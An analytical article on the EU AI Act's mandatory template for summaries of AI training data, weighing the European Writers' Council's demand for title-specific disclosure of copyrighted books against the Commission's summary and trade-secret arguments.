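# The European Writers' Council's criticism of the EU template for summaries of AI training data

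## What the AI Act requires companies to publish about training data

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the material they trained them on. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Companies must write the summary using a template that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025. The European Writers' Council (EWC), a federation of writers' and translators' associations, calls the template useless to authors because it doesn't require companies to name the works they used. The Commission replies that the law requires only a summary and that companies have trade secrets to protect. Who is right depends partly on a few phrases in the Act and partly on some thresholds in the template.

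### The wording of the law

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the Act, every provider must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers. A provider is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Providers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements, but they must still publish the summary.

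The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed", as the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out while the template was still in preparation. Recital 107 comes closest to defining it. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law; they help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reproduces recital 107 in full.

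Both sides can find support in the recital. It favours a short document by stating that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets and confidential business information. But it also states that the summary should help anyone with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, "to exercise and enforce their rights" under EU law. One way to do this, according to the recital, is to list the main data collections, such as large public or private databases, and give a narrative explanation of the other sources. The recital does not require a list of individual works, but it does not rule one out either. To enforce a copyright, an author generally has to show that somebody copied a particular book, and the recital gives no guidance on what should happen when a generally comprehensive summary does not help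 the author do so.

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large amounts of text or other data. It usually involves making copies, for which copyright law would normally require permission. The exception for text and data mining matters to authors because it removes that requirement in two situations, set out in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, make such copies for scientific research if they have lawful access to the works. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access, including companies, make them for any purpose. Under Article 4(3), rightsholders can opt out of this general exception by expressly reserving their rights, for example by machine-readable means for online content. The opt-out does not apply to research under Article 3.

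One question in *Like Company v Google*, which the Court of Justice of the EU heard in 2026, is whether Article 4 covers the training of AI models at all, as the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026) reported. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, alleges among other things that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinion does not bind the Court, advised it not to answer the questions on training. A press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google used these articles for training, and training is not an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publisher's right covers. The public summary might be expected to ease the first problem, a lack of evidence about what went into a model. Despite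 this advice, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, takes the view that training involves copying protected works and examines whether Article 4 exempts the copies.

Providers may also sign the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet the Act's duties, including the duty under Article 53(1)(c) to have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs. The template is separate from the Code and is mandatory for all providers, whether they sign or not. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the template as the sole guidance for the public summary.

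### The template, field by field

The template has three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and questions about how the provider processed the data. It covers all stages of training, from the first pass over huge quantities of text to later fine-tuning, and all content, whether or not it is protected by copyright. It does not cover material that a model looks up while answering a question, such as a news article that a chatbot retrieves from the web, unless the model is also trained on it.

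The provider identifies itself and the model in the first part of the template, and gives the date the model reached the EU market. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model names the original model and reports only on the data it added.

The provider then ticks the types of data it used (text, images, audio, video or other) and picks one of three size ranges for each. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 English words. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion pictures for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. Beside each size, the provider gives a general description of the content. The Commission's examples include fiction, non-fiction, scientific text and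 press publications. The provider also gives the month it last collected data and describes the languages in the data. A novelist can learn from this part that a model was trained on fiction, but not which writers' work was used.

Authors would look for their own work in the list of data sources. The list begins with publicly available datasets, which third parties have compiled and anyone can download for free. The Commission notes on the form that data that is free to download may still be protected by rights. A provider must name and link to such a dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the publicly available data of one type used in training. The provider measures size after filtering and may not split up a dataset to stay below the threshold.

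At most 33 datasets can exceed the 3% threshold for any one type of data, because 34 such shares would add up to more than 100%. If a provider trained on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 books of 100,000 words each comes to about 27 billion tokens, so the provider need not name it. A general description is enough for datasets below the threshold. The Commission suggests, but does not require, that this description mention that some of the content is under copyright.

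The template requires much less detail about licensed data. Providers must state whether they have concluded commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders or their representatives, and tick the types of data covered. They do not have to disclose the licensors, the amount of material supplied or the works included.

For other private datasets, such as those bought from a data broker, the provider lists the main ones by name if they are "publicly known" and otherwise describes their content in general terms. The Commission does not specify how well known a dataset has to be. In practice, this part of the summary will mostly name datasets that were already public knowledge, unless a provider volunteers more.

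The most detailed questions concern data that the provider, or someone acting for it, scraped from websites. The provider must name its crawlers, the programs that visit sites and copy their pages, and state their purpose and the period of collection. It must also describe the kinds of sites they visited and how they behaved, for instance whether they respected paywalls and robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. It must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. A small or medium-sized firm must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

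A large company that scraped a million domains would publish the names of 100,000 of them, while a start-up that did the same would publish 1,000. The list gives only domain names, such as "example.com", and not individual pages. An author's small personal website is unlikely to appear on it, and an author whose texts are on a big platform will see only the platform's name. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped and used a domain that is not on the list.

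What a provider must report about web text also depends on who collected it. Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages, counts as a publicly available dataset because a third party compiled it. A provider that takes its web text from there must name the archive if it is above 3%, but does not have to list any domains for it. Two companies could therefore train on the same pages and publish very different summaries.

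Three further fields complete the list:

- **User data.** The provider states whether it trained on what people typed into its AI models, or on data from its other services, such as mail or social media, and describes those services in general terms.
- **Synthetic data.** This is material that another AI model generated. The provider names that model if it is on the market. If it is not, the provider gives some information about it, including a general description of its training data where this is known and rightsholders need it.
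- **Other sources.** This field takes whatever is left, including offline material that the provider digitised itself. A company that scanned printed books would report them here, in a narrative description, without a list of titles.

In the third part, the provider states whether it has signed the Code of Practice and describes what it did to respect opt-outs before and during data collection, including which opt-out protocols it honours. If it obtained datasets from third parties, it also describes their opt-out measures where applicable. The provider then describes in general terms how it kept illegal content out of the training data. For this purpose, the Commission counts the unauthorised use of works protected by intellectual property rights as illegal content, along with child sexual abuse material and terrorist content.

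Most fields have an optional box for further remarks. In the box on scraped data, the Commission says providers might add web addresses and "the sources of individual works". The EWC wants to make something like this mandatory for all training data. It calls this title-specific documentation, meaning a record of each work that a provider used.

### Dates, fines and drafting history

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A provider must put the public summary on its website, and on every other public channel through which it distributes the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market. If it trains the model further on new data that makes the summary out of date, it must update the summary at six-month intervals, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave gaps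 where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, if they state and justify those gaps.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty to publish took effect. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but recital 108 excludes any "work-by-work assessment" of the training data for copyright compliance. Authors who suspect an infringement still have to pursue it under copyright law, which the Act does not change.

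The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the duty to publish a summary or its timetable. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal exchanges with a provider, and to keep its formal powers for cases that these do not resolve. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and has also opened a tool for complaints.

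The template took about a year to write. The AI Office held a consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received over 430 responses. Rightsholders and non-governmental organisations wanted all sources disclosed work by work, while AI companies opposed naming individual works or web addresses. On 17 January 2025, the AI Office presented a preliminary version, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), to a working group on the Code of Practice and gave participants two weeks to comment in at most 500 words. The final version takes account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including providers, rightsholders' organisations, academics and public authorities.

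Neither the preliminary nor the final template includes a list of works. The final template is stricter on one point, because the threshold for naming public datasets fell from 5% to 3% and providers now apply it to each type of data separately. Most of the other changes reduced what authors can find out. In January 2025 the AI Office wanted providers to give actual sizes for every category of source, including licensed data, but the final template has a single broad range per type of data. The Office also wanted them to name all private datasets above 5% of their category, except licensed ones, whether publicly known or not. Providers were to give the 10% list of domains separately for text, images and other types of data, and to describe how they found and removed opted-out works after collection. The final template omits the question about removing opted-out works.

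The Commission allowed for a review of the template based on experience, if necessary before enforcement started. The Commission's download page gives the template's publication date as 24 July 2025 and lists no revised version.

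## The European Writers' Council's case against the template

The EWC, founded in 1977, speaks only for people who write and translate books. Its 55 member associations, in 34 European countries, some outside the EU, represent more than 260,000 authors, according to its submission to a European Parliament committee, *Cultural and Creative Sectors in the Age of AI* (2026). Publishers are not members, and their interests sometimes differ from those of authors.

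In feedback to Parliament in July 2025, the European Writers' Council (2025) reported that over half of its members claimed the right to refuse any use of their books by AI companies, under any condition. About 15% were ready to license their work in return for full control and substantial payment. Both groups need to know which books a company has used, either to object or to ask for money.

The EWC responded to the template within a day, in *EWC's Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025), dated 25 July. Most of the paper concerns the Code of Practice. Its main criticism of the template comes from the EWC's secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, who argues that the template "actively prevents the enforcement of rights for individual works" because it does not require title-specific documentation.

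"Prevents" goes too far, since the template takes no rights away from authors. The EWC put the point better in its 2026 submission, when it complained that authors are "expected to bear the burden of proof without access to the evidence". Copyright protects each work separately, so a translator who suspects that a company copied her version of a novel has to prove that it copied that text, and the company holds the records. Despite the aim stated in recital 107, a summary that names only datasets and domains does little to help her. A company that has filled in the form correctly can also tell her that it has done what the Act requires.

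The EWC's separate complaints about the Code mostly concern how companies obtain and handle books. The EWC objects that signatories need to exclude piracy websites only if these operate on a "commercial scale", and that the drafters removed a provision requiring developers to assess the legality of datasets they obtain from others. It also objects that companies do not have to confirm to authors that they have respected an opt-out. It gives the Code some credit for firmer wording than in earlier drafts and for requiring measures against infringing output. Even with a better Code, authors would still not learn which books a company had used. The EWC also signed an open letter on "public transparency", *Code of Practice* (2025), but that letter is about companies' safety documents rather than training data.

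The charge that industry had privileged access also concerns the Code. More than 1,400 organisations and individuals took part in the nine months of drafting, and the EWC had representatives in all four working groups. Nina George, its commissioner for political affairs, nevertheless calls the procedure "a pseudo-democratic illusion". She alleges that AI providers had regular informal discussions of their own and saw the final draft before the Member States did. In a heading, the EWC also alleges industry influence on the template, but it gives no example of special access to the template's drafting. The template became less demanding in several respects between January and July 2025. Industry influence might explain that, but so might the Commission's own view of trade secrets.

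The EWC asked the Member States to send both texts "back to the drawing board".

### What, where and when

Ten months earlier, during the AI Office's consultation, the EWC had described the record it wanted. In *EWC contribution to the AI Office consultation* (2024), it asked for a record of every title developers used, with its copyright information and format. The record would also give the web address or platform each work came from, or the dataset builder or research partner that supplied it, and the date and time it was collected.

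The record would begin with the first crawl and cover everyone who later passed the work on. The EWC is particularly worried about universities that collect texts under the research exception, from which authors cannot opt out, and then share them with a commercial partner. These authors may never hear of the transfer, even though they have the right to opt out of commercial use. The EWC also mentions suppliers that transcribe videos and sell the text as a dataset, which makes the original works hard to trace.

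Measured against these demands, the EWC slightly exaggerates when it calls the template "useless". In 2024 it complained that OpenAI and others described their training data merely as "publicly available", without a list of datasets or a narrative explanation that authors could use. Providers must now at least name their large public datasets and the main domains they scraped. Book authors get much less information, because a provider may describe what it used only as "fiction" and give no date except the month in which it last collected any data.

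### The opt-out argument

The EWC's most developed argument for naming titles starts from the opt-out. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Under Article 4, a company may copy a work to which it has lawful access unless the rightsholder has opted out.
2. Authors have to opt out work by work.
3. A company violates an opt-out only if it copies that particular work while the opt-out is in force.
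4. To show a violation, an author must therefore know that the company copied the work, and when.
5. The template does not require providers to disclose either fact.
6. Authors therefore cannot enforce their opt-outs.

The EWC states the second step explicitly when it says that because authors must opt out "for EVERY work", the documentation must also be specific to each work. The steps about timing come from the EWC's reasons for wanting dates.

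*DSM Directive Survey* (2026) contains the EWC's answers, given in May 2026, to a questionnaire for the review of the copyright directive. Asked whether commercial users had respected authors' opt-outs, the EWC answered "no", but explained that without documentation for each title authors "do not know at all". Elsewhere it asserts that all opt-outs by European writers and translators "are ignored, deleted, cropped". If authors cannot check, the EWC cannot know this either. Authors' inability to find out is a better argument for disclosure than the claim that every opt-out is ignored.

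The second step is more accurate about books in practice than about the law. The directive requires an express reservation, but does not say that each work needs a separate one. A newspaper can reserve its rights in everything on its website with a few lines in robots.txt. If its domain then appears in a provider's summary, and the provider's crawlers were active only after the newspaper opted out, it has good evidence of a violation without seeing a list of articles. The lists of domains are incomplete, but for some websites the template does what the EWC says it cannot do.

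A book is harder to track. The same novel may exist as an e-book, a paperback, a library's scan and a pirated file, and each translation adds more copies. Robots.txt helps only with texts that have a web address. The book sector has no common standard for opt-outs. Some publishers put them in the imprint, the page with the copyright notice, while others use metadata or a web protocol called TDMRep. Authors can rarely add an opt-out to the published file themselves, and according to the EWC, Amazon offers self-publishing authors no machine-readable opt-out.

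Copies also lose their opt-outs. ALCS, a British authors' society, points out that the technical ways to opt out depend on web addresses or file metadata, and that works often become separated from these. George says in *Dear Member States, dear European Commission* (2026), the EWC's position paper for the directive's fifth anniversary, that "there will always be a file without rights reservation", especially for books published before 2021.

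All this strengthens the case for naming titles, since no author can track every copy of a book. But titles alone might not be enough, because a company that admitted to using a novel could reply that its copy carried no opt-out. The author would then need to know where the copy came from, and might have to persuade a court that an opt-out in one edition protects the others. So the EWC has good reason to ask for the source of each work along with its title.

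Article 4 requires lawful access, so a company that downloaded a book from a pirate library such as Library Genesis would struggle to rely on the exception even if the author had never opted out. In that case the author needs the title and the source, and the date is less important.

Piracy cases also show that the sixth step is too absolute, because authors sometimes find out by other means that their books were used. The EWC cites US court documents about Meta's use of pirate libraries. Its members have also found their books in a database of Library Genesis titles that the American magazine *The Atlantic* published. Some have got chatbots to reproduce passages from their work. But these methods depend on luck, or on lawsuits that few writers can afford. It would be fairer to say that most authors have no reliable way to check whether companies respect their opt-outs.

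### Why dates matter

The directive's exceptions had to be in national law by June 2021. The EWC estimates that around 13.5 million books published in Europe before then, counting all formats, carry no machine-readable opt-out, and that adding one now would cost the book market hundreds of millions of euros. It would like AI companies not to use any of these books.

It also argues that the exceptions do not apply retroactively, and concludes that any copying before that date was an infringement. This is too sweeping, because whether copying infringed also depends on where it took place and what the law there allowed at the time. But the date could determine whether a company can invoke Article 4.

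Timing also matters for newer opt-outs. Suppose a developer copied a novel in 2022, the publisher added an opt-out in January 2024, and the developer trained another model on the same collection of texts in 2025. In a joint letter to Parliament in 2025, the European Writers' Council and other organisations called it an open question whether authors can enforce such an opt-out retroactively.

For the second model, the EWC says the developer must check for opt-outs again before reusing the novel. It argues that companies build each new language model from scratch, on old texts as well as new ones. Some releases, however, only fine-tune an existing model. The template would not help the author in this example, because the provider would state when it last collected data for the 2025 model, but not whether the data included the novel, when it first copied the novel or whether it checked for an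 opt-out before using it again.

### If the exception does not apply

The EWC makes this argument only for the sake of discussion, because it denies that the text and data mining exceptions cover generative AI. It wants companies to ask authors for permission before using their work. In an April 2026 resolution, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national parliamentarians from 46 countries that is separate from the EU, asked states to clarify in national law that the exceptions do not apply to AI training. The EWC welcomed the resolution in *Council of Europe says "Yes to Authors' Rights"* (2026). PACE resolutions do not bind governments, and the EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether the exceptions cover AI training.

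If the EWC is right that Article 4 does not apply to generative AI, opt-outs become irrelevant and the EWC's demand for exact dates matters much less. A company that trained on a novel without permission would have infringed copyright whether it did so before or after an opt-out. The author would still have to prove that the company used the novel, so the demand for titles is sound on either reading of the law.

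Authors who want to be paid need the titles too. When a draft report in Parliament proposed that AI companies pay compensation as a percentage of their turnover, the EWC replied that nobody could divide such a sum fairly without knowing which works the companies had used, when and for what. For generative AI, the EWC considers a five-figure sum the minimum for a single use of one book.

The EWC is more reluctant to have authors list their own works. It rejects any compulsory register that would protect only the works entered in it, and argues that such a register would make the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, meaningless. It would, however, consider a directory, perhaps run by the EU's Intellectual Property Office, in which authors could state their preferences. The directory could use identifiers such as the ISBN, which identifies an edition of a book, or the International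 Standard Content Code (ISCC). Software derives an ISCC from a file's content, so the code can help identify a text even after somebody has removed its metadata.

Such a directory could make it more practical to document individual titles, because companies could compare their files with it automatically. But authors who had not entered their books would benefit less, and the directory alone would not show what a company had used in the past.

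### From the joint statement to the "Nutri-Score"

Five days after its position paper, the EWC joined 39 other organisations in the statement *A betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives* (2025). The signatories included federations of publishers, journalists, composers, actors, film producers and record companies. They denied that the template would provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used in training, and called on the Commission to revisit it along with the Code and its guidelines.

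The signatories' main legal point was that lawmakers had designed the Act's copyright provisions to help rightsholders enforce their rights. The words they quoted closely follow recital 107, which creates no duty of its own. The signatories agreed that the template was inadequate, but they did not ask for a list of works, and the statement does not show that all 40 wanted the EWC's remedy.

The EWC has since widened its demands. In its anniversary paper of June 2026, it asked the Commission to remove the text and data mining exceptions altogether, and it repeated the request in its submission to Parliament on 1 September. If the exceptions do not cover generative AI, as the EWC believes, removing them would settle the dispute. If they do, removing them would let authors refuse the use of their work without having to opt out.

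In the September submission, the EWC calls the template "a perfect instrument to avoid any senseful transparency". It wants all developers, including non-commercial ones, to document where they obtained each book and how they used it. As a new example, it describes Anthropic and Amazon buying printed books in bulk, scanning them and destroying the paper copies. These old books carry no machine-readable opt-out, and under the template a company only has to describe such scans in general terms.

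The submission also focuses much more on what AI systems produce. The EWC wants labels on AI-generated books so that readers know what they are buying, and suggests a graded label "like an energy diagnostic score". In the title of a statement published on 16 October 2026, it demands a "Nutri-Score" for the whole AI value chain, "from input to output". The Nutri-Score is a food label that grades nutritional quality from A to E. Such a grade might help readers compare products, but it could not show whether a company had used a particular book. To check that, authors would still need the record of titles that the EWC has been asking for since 2024.

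More than 150 book publishers have made a similar demand, calling on the EU to make AI developers disclose the works they use to train generative models, according to The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from 9 October.

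## The Commission's defence and the dispute over trade secrets

The European Commission gave its reasons in the explanatory notice published with the template on 24 July 2025. It answers the demand for title-specific documentation in one sentence, arguing that requiring details of the specific works used would "go beyond the requirement" in Article 53(1)(d), under which providers must provide "just a 'summary'".

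The Commission does not mention trade secrets in that sentence. It cites them later in the notice as the reason for several narrower limits, such as the incomplete list of domains. Even if the Commission accepted that book titles are not trade secrets, it could still object that a list of them is not a summary.

### A minimum for many readers

The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline". Providers may disclose more, but a company gains little by publishing a list of books that their authors could use against it in court, and the Commission offers nothing in return. Scottish Legal News' *The EU's AI training data template* describes the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

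The Commission also expects the summary to help readers other than authors, including people whose personal data a company may have used and businesses that want to know whether a model's training data is diverse enough for their product. Researchers could use it to study a model's limitations, and competitors could check whether a provider had trained on the output of other companies' models. Most of these readers would find a few clear pages more useful than millions of titles. That is a good reason to make the summary readable, but a weaker reason to omit titles altogether, since a company could list them in a searchable annex.

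For disputes about particular works, the Commission points to mediation and the courts, since the AI Office does not check work by work. The Commission also recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but only for works that rightsholders have made available on those domains. This would help a blogger more than a novelist whose book a company took from a pirate library.

While the AI Office was preparing the template, some AI companies argued for disclosing less, according to *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024). Alexandra Bensamoun, a law professor, chaired the task force for the council that advises France's culture minister on copyright. The task force heard both rightsholders and AI companies, but its purpose was to support France's negotiating position. It reported that some providers thought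 it enough to name the main datasets, state the types of data, say whether they had used public data (without specifying which) and explain how they processed it. They argued that a list of web addresses would reveal trade secrets.

The final template requires, among other things, a list of domains and details about crawlers, but it does not require companies to publish individual web addresses. *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the civil society group Open Future, reports that developers often cite trade secrets when asked about the sources and composition of their data.

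*EU Training Data Transparency*, a policy brief by the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, treats the summary as a trade-off between trade secrets and the public's need for information. It adds that privacy, science and fair competition, as well as copyright, depend on this information. *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025), a comment by the think tank Bruegel on a draft of the Code, argues that EU copyright rules already restrict access to protected content for training unnecessarily.

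### Does a summary have to name works?

The ordinary meaning of "summary" supports the Commission, since few people would call a complete list of a million books a summary. The examples in recital 107 are collections rather than single works, and the recital provides for a narrative form, which is poorly suited to a list. Slaughter and May concluded from the recital that a provider need not specify each copyrighted work.

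That does not prove that the Commission could not have asked for titles. Bensamoun and colleagues argue that it could, because recital 107 mentions the main data collections only as an example. Some participants inferred from recital 108, which excludes work-by-work assessment, that the summary cannot list individual works. The task force replies that this recital limits what the AI Office has to check, not what providers have to disclose. Both points are sound, and a regulator can require information without checking every item.

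The task force's argument about the Act's wording is weaker. The Act requires a summary of the "content" used for training, which the task force takes to mean the sources, as opposed to "data" that a developer has already filtered and structured. It concludes that a provider may leave out technical processing but must list its sources in full. But recital 107 uses both words, and gives transparency about "the data" as the purpose of the summary.

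The task force argues mainly from the law's purpose. EU courts interpret laws so that they have a practical effect, and lawmakers wanted the summary to help rightsholders enforce their rights. The task force concludes that the summary must let rightsholders determine whether a company used their works, even if that takes billions of lines. This conclusion stretches the recital, in which the summary's aim is to facilitate enforcement. A summary could do that by giving rightsholders a starting point, without giving them all the evidence they need. The recital also mentions the need to protect trade secrets in the same sentence.

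The task force asked for less than the EWC did. It recommended web addresses and dates for scraped material, documentation of datasets, and unique identifiers where available, which for books could be ISBNs. Authors could then find many of their books without a record of each title's copyright information and history.

Other copyright scholars have been more cautious. The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion from an association of academics, also argues that the summary must be meaningful in practice, and takes this to mean that providers should disclose how and when they respected opt-outs. It asks the Commission to clarify what providers must reveal about their lawful access to works, but does not conclude that they must name the works.

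On the most plausible reading, the Act allows the Commission to ask for titles but does not require it to. The EWC therefore has a stronger case that the Commission chose badly than that it broke the law. The Commission says the template requires specific details where people need them to exercise their rights "in a meaningful manner". Book authors need titles for this purpose, and the Commission does not explain why titles do not meet its standard.

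The Commission could also have required a shorter list, with titles only for books that a provider obtained as books, and relied on the list of domains for web pages. Such a rule would miss novels pasted onto websites, because the provider might not know what they were, but it would cover the large book collections that worry the European Writers' Council (EWC) most. According to the EWC (2026), the pirate collections that Meta and other developers used contained 7.5 million copyrighted books. At 100 characters per entry, a list of their authors and titles would take up less than a gigabyte.

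### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive protects information that meets all of these conditions:

- It is secret. People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have easy access to it, "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components".
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

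A list of a million book titles might be secret even if each title is public, because the first condition also covers information taken as a whole. A developer may have spent years finding out which books improve a model, and a rival with the list could copy the selection. The second condition, that the information has commercial value because it is secret, is harder to meet for a developer that downloaded an entire pirate library such as Library Genesis. Rivals can find such a library themselves, so secrecy may be valuable mainly because it prevents lawsuits. The definition leaves open whether it protects that kind of commercial value.

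Lawmakers can also require companies to reveal genuine trade secrets. As Bensamoun and colleagues point out, the directive does not affect EU or national rules that require companies to disclose such information publicly in the public interest. The task force also cites an Advocate General's opinion of September 2024 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about automated credit checks. He argued that trade secrets could not override a person's right under data protection law to understand how a company had reached a decision about them. The task force thinks the same reasoning can apply to copyright. The comparison is imperfect because the aim of helping rightsholders comes from a recital that also protects trade secrets.

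In the notice, the European Commission cites trade secrets as a reason for treating some data sources differently from others. This argument is stronger for some of the resulting limits than for others.

The template asks for little information about licensed data because the rightsholders concerned are parties to the agreements. A publisher that signs a contract with an AI company is a party to it, but the publisher's authors may not be. Even so, Bensamoun and colleagues accept that making providers name their licensing partners would violate trade secrecy, though they find it paradoxical that companies treat the list of their contracts as secret while announcing some of those contracts in the press.

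Providers must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known. This rule closely follows the directive's first condition, because information that is already public cannot be secret. But the rule also lets providers withhold the name of every dataset that isn't publicly known, whether or not the name has commercial value.

The Commission's defence is strongest on the data mix, meaning how much of each source went into a model. Providers give only a broad size range for each type of data. The exact proportions may be an important part of a developer's know-how. Authors rarely need them to prove that a company copied a book, though they might need them later to negotiate a fair payment.

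The partial list of domains is harder to justify. The Commission says the partial list balances transparency with trade secrets, but does not explain which secrets the remaining 90% of domains would reveal. A full list might, for example, show rivals where a company had found good material in a rare language. But small website owners who want to know whether a company used their sites are not its rivals. Bensamoun and colleagues add that trade secrecy is difficult to claim for text from Common Crawl, which anyone can download.

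### Ingredients and recipes

Authors' organisations accept that AI companies have some legitimate secrets. In December 2024, thirteen organisations of authors, performers and other creative workers, including the EWC and the literary translators' federation CEATL, sent the Commission an *Open letter to Executive Vice-President of the European Commission*. They wrote that "a recipe may remain secret but that does not justify stealing the ingredients."

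The French task force used the same comparison that month, but held that a provider can publish its ingredients, meaning the content it collected, while keeping its methods of filtering and processing secret. The signatories of the open letter recognise a trade secret as legitimate only if the company acquired the material legally. That test is hard to apply, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company acquired a book legally until they know that the company used it and where it got it. The company may also reply that Article 4 allowed the copying.

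The EWC and CEATL were also among the 40 signatories of a statement of 28 March 2025, along with publishers and record companies. The European Writers' Council's *WE ALL can't support THIS* (2025) reproduces the statement. The signatories mainly attack the third draft of the Code, but they also call for an effective template and warn that "misusing trade secret law to hide infringements" would make the obligation meaningless. They say companies could provide useful information "with little technical or financial effort", but give no figures to support this.

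The warning came four months before the final template, so it was not a response to the limits the Commission eventually chose. The European Writers' Council (EWC) did not raise trade secrets again in its own paper of July 2025. The argument about them is as much the wider coalition's as the EWC's.

Companies could also disclose information without making it public. Bensamoun and colleagues suggest that a provider and a rightsholder could sign a confidentiality agreement, as parties to other negotiations often do. They also point out that confirming or denying the use of a particular work differs from revealing a company's overall method. They think the AI Office could respond to an author's complaint by requiring the provider to prove that it had not used the work. The Commission's notice leaves little room for this because it says the Office will supervise the summaries without checking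 whether providers used specific content.

### Parliament's itemised list

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament backed the authors' main demand in a resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which does not bind the Commission. In recital Y, Parliament calls for "an itemised list" of all the copyright-protected material that a provider trained on. It also wants the list to cover works that AI systems look up while answering users, which the template leaves out.

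Recital Y adds that mere information about the third-party content a company used is not a trade secret under EU law. This is too sweeping, because the directive can protect a valuable selection of works as a trade secret even if each title is public. Parliament could have argued more safely that the public interest justifies disclosure even where the selection is a trade secret.

The itemised list appears only in the recitals. In the request itself, paragraph 12, Parliament asks for documentation of sources to go to a trusted intermediary such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). It also recommends that the Commission keep working with providers and others to improve the template. In the same paragraph, Parliament calls for a balance between transparency and trade secrets, but the wording ties this to the records that companies would keep of crawling for live answers.

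An intermediary could let providers disclose the full list while protecting trade secrets. A provider would give its list to the EUIPO, which would notify rightsholders whose works were on it without showing competitors the whole selection. Parliament also wants the intermediary to have the powers and resources to assess whether providers have met their transparency obligations. The EUIPO would need a reliable way to match files to authors, which would be difficult for texts without identifiers.

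Parliament also asked the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption of use. If a translator sued a provider that had not fully documented its training data, the court would assume that the provider had used her translation unless it proved otherwise. If she won, the provider would also pay her reasonable legal costs. The provider could presumably still argue that an exception such as Article 4 made the use lawful, since the presumption concerns use.

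Parliament's proposed presumption would address the EWC's complaint that authors bear the burden of proof without access to the evidence. It would also give companies a strong reason to keep searchable records of their training data, because a provider could use them to rebut a mistaken claim and without them might have to answer for books it had never used. Completing the template correctly would not necessarily protect a provider, because Parliament ties the presumption to the fuller transparency obligations in its resolution. The EU would need new legislation to introduce the presumption.

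Another request concerns an opt-out list managed by the EUIPO. In the European Writers' Council's *Joint Statement by EWC, EFJ and CEATL on the Own Initiative Report* (2025), writers, journalists and translators thanked Parliament's rapporteur, Axel Voss, for recognising the need for title-specific transparency, but objected to a register that would protect only those who signed up. The adopted text partly meets this objection by stating that a new mechanism should not invalidate earlier refusals.

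### The Commission's reply

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, written before June 2026, defends the template as "a clear and uniform framework" intended to let rightsholders assess the use of their content. The follow-up lists what the summaries should contain, including large public datasets, crawlers and the main scraped domains, but not individual works. It does not respond to the proposals for an itemised list and a presumption of use.

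The Commission promises to monitor how the template works and to review it where necessary. It will also "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need to license their works and enforce their rights, and will investigate ways to strengthen their position in enforcement. The Commission thus comes close to conceding that the template may not be enough on its own, but it does not commit to any particular measure or set a deadline.

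The Commission's most concrete plan is for a registry in which rightsholders could record their opt-outs, and it was finalising a study on the idea. The registry would identify works by digital fingerprints, which, like the ISCC, do not depend on metadata. The Commission presents the registry as an additional way to opt out and wants it to comply with the Berne Convention.

On 2 June 2026, the AI Office held a workshop on machine-readable opt-outs. Afterwards CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, urged the office to recognise IPTC metadata, a long-established standard for images. Better opt-outs would make it easier for authors to refuse future uses of their work, but would not reveal whether a company had already trained a model on it.

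## What authors can learn from the summaries published so far

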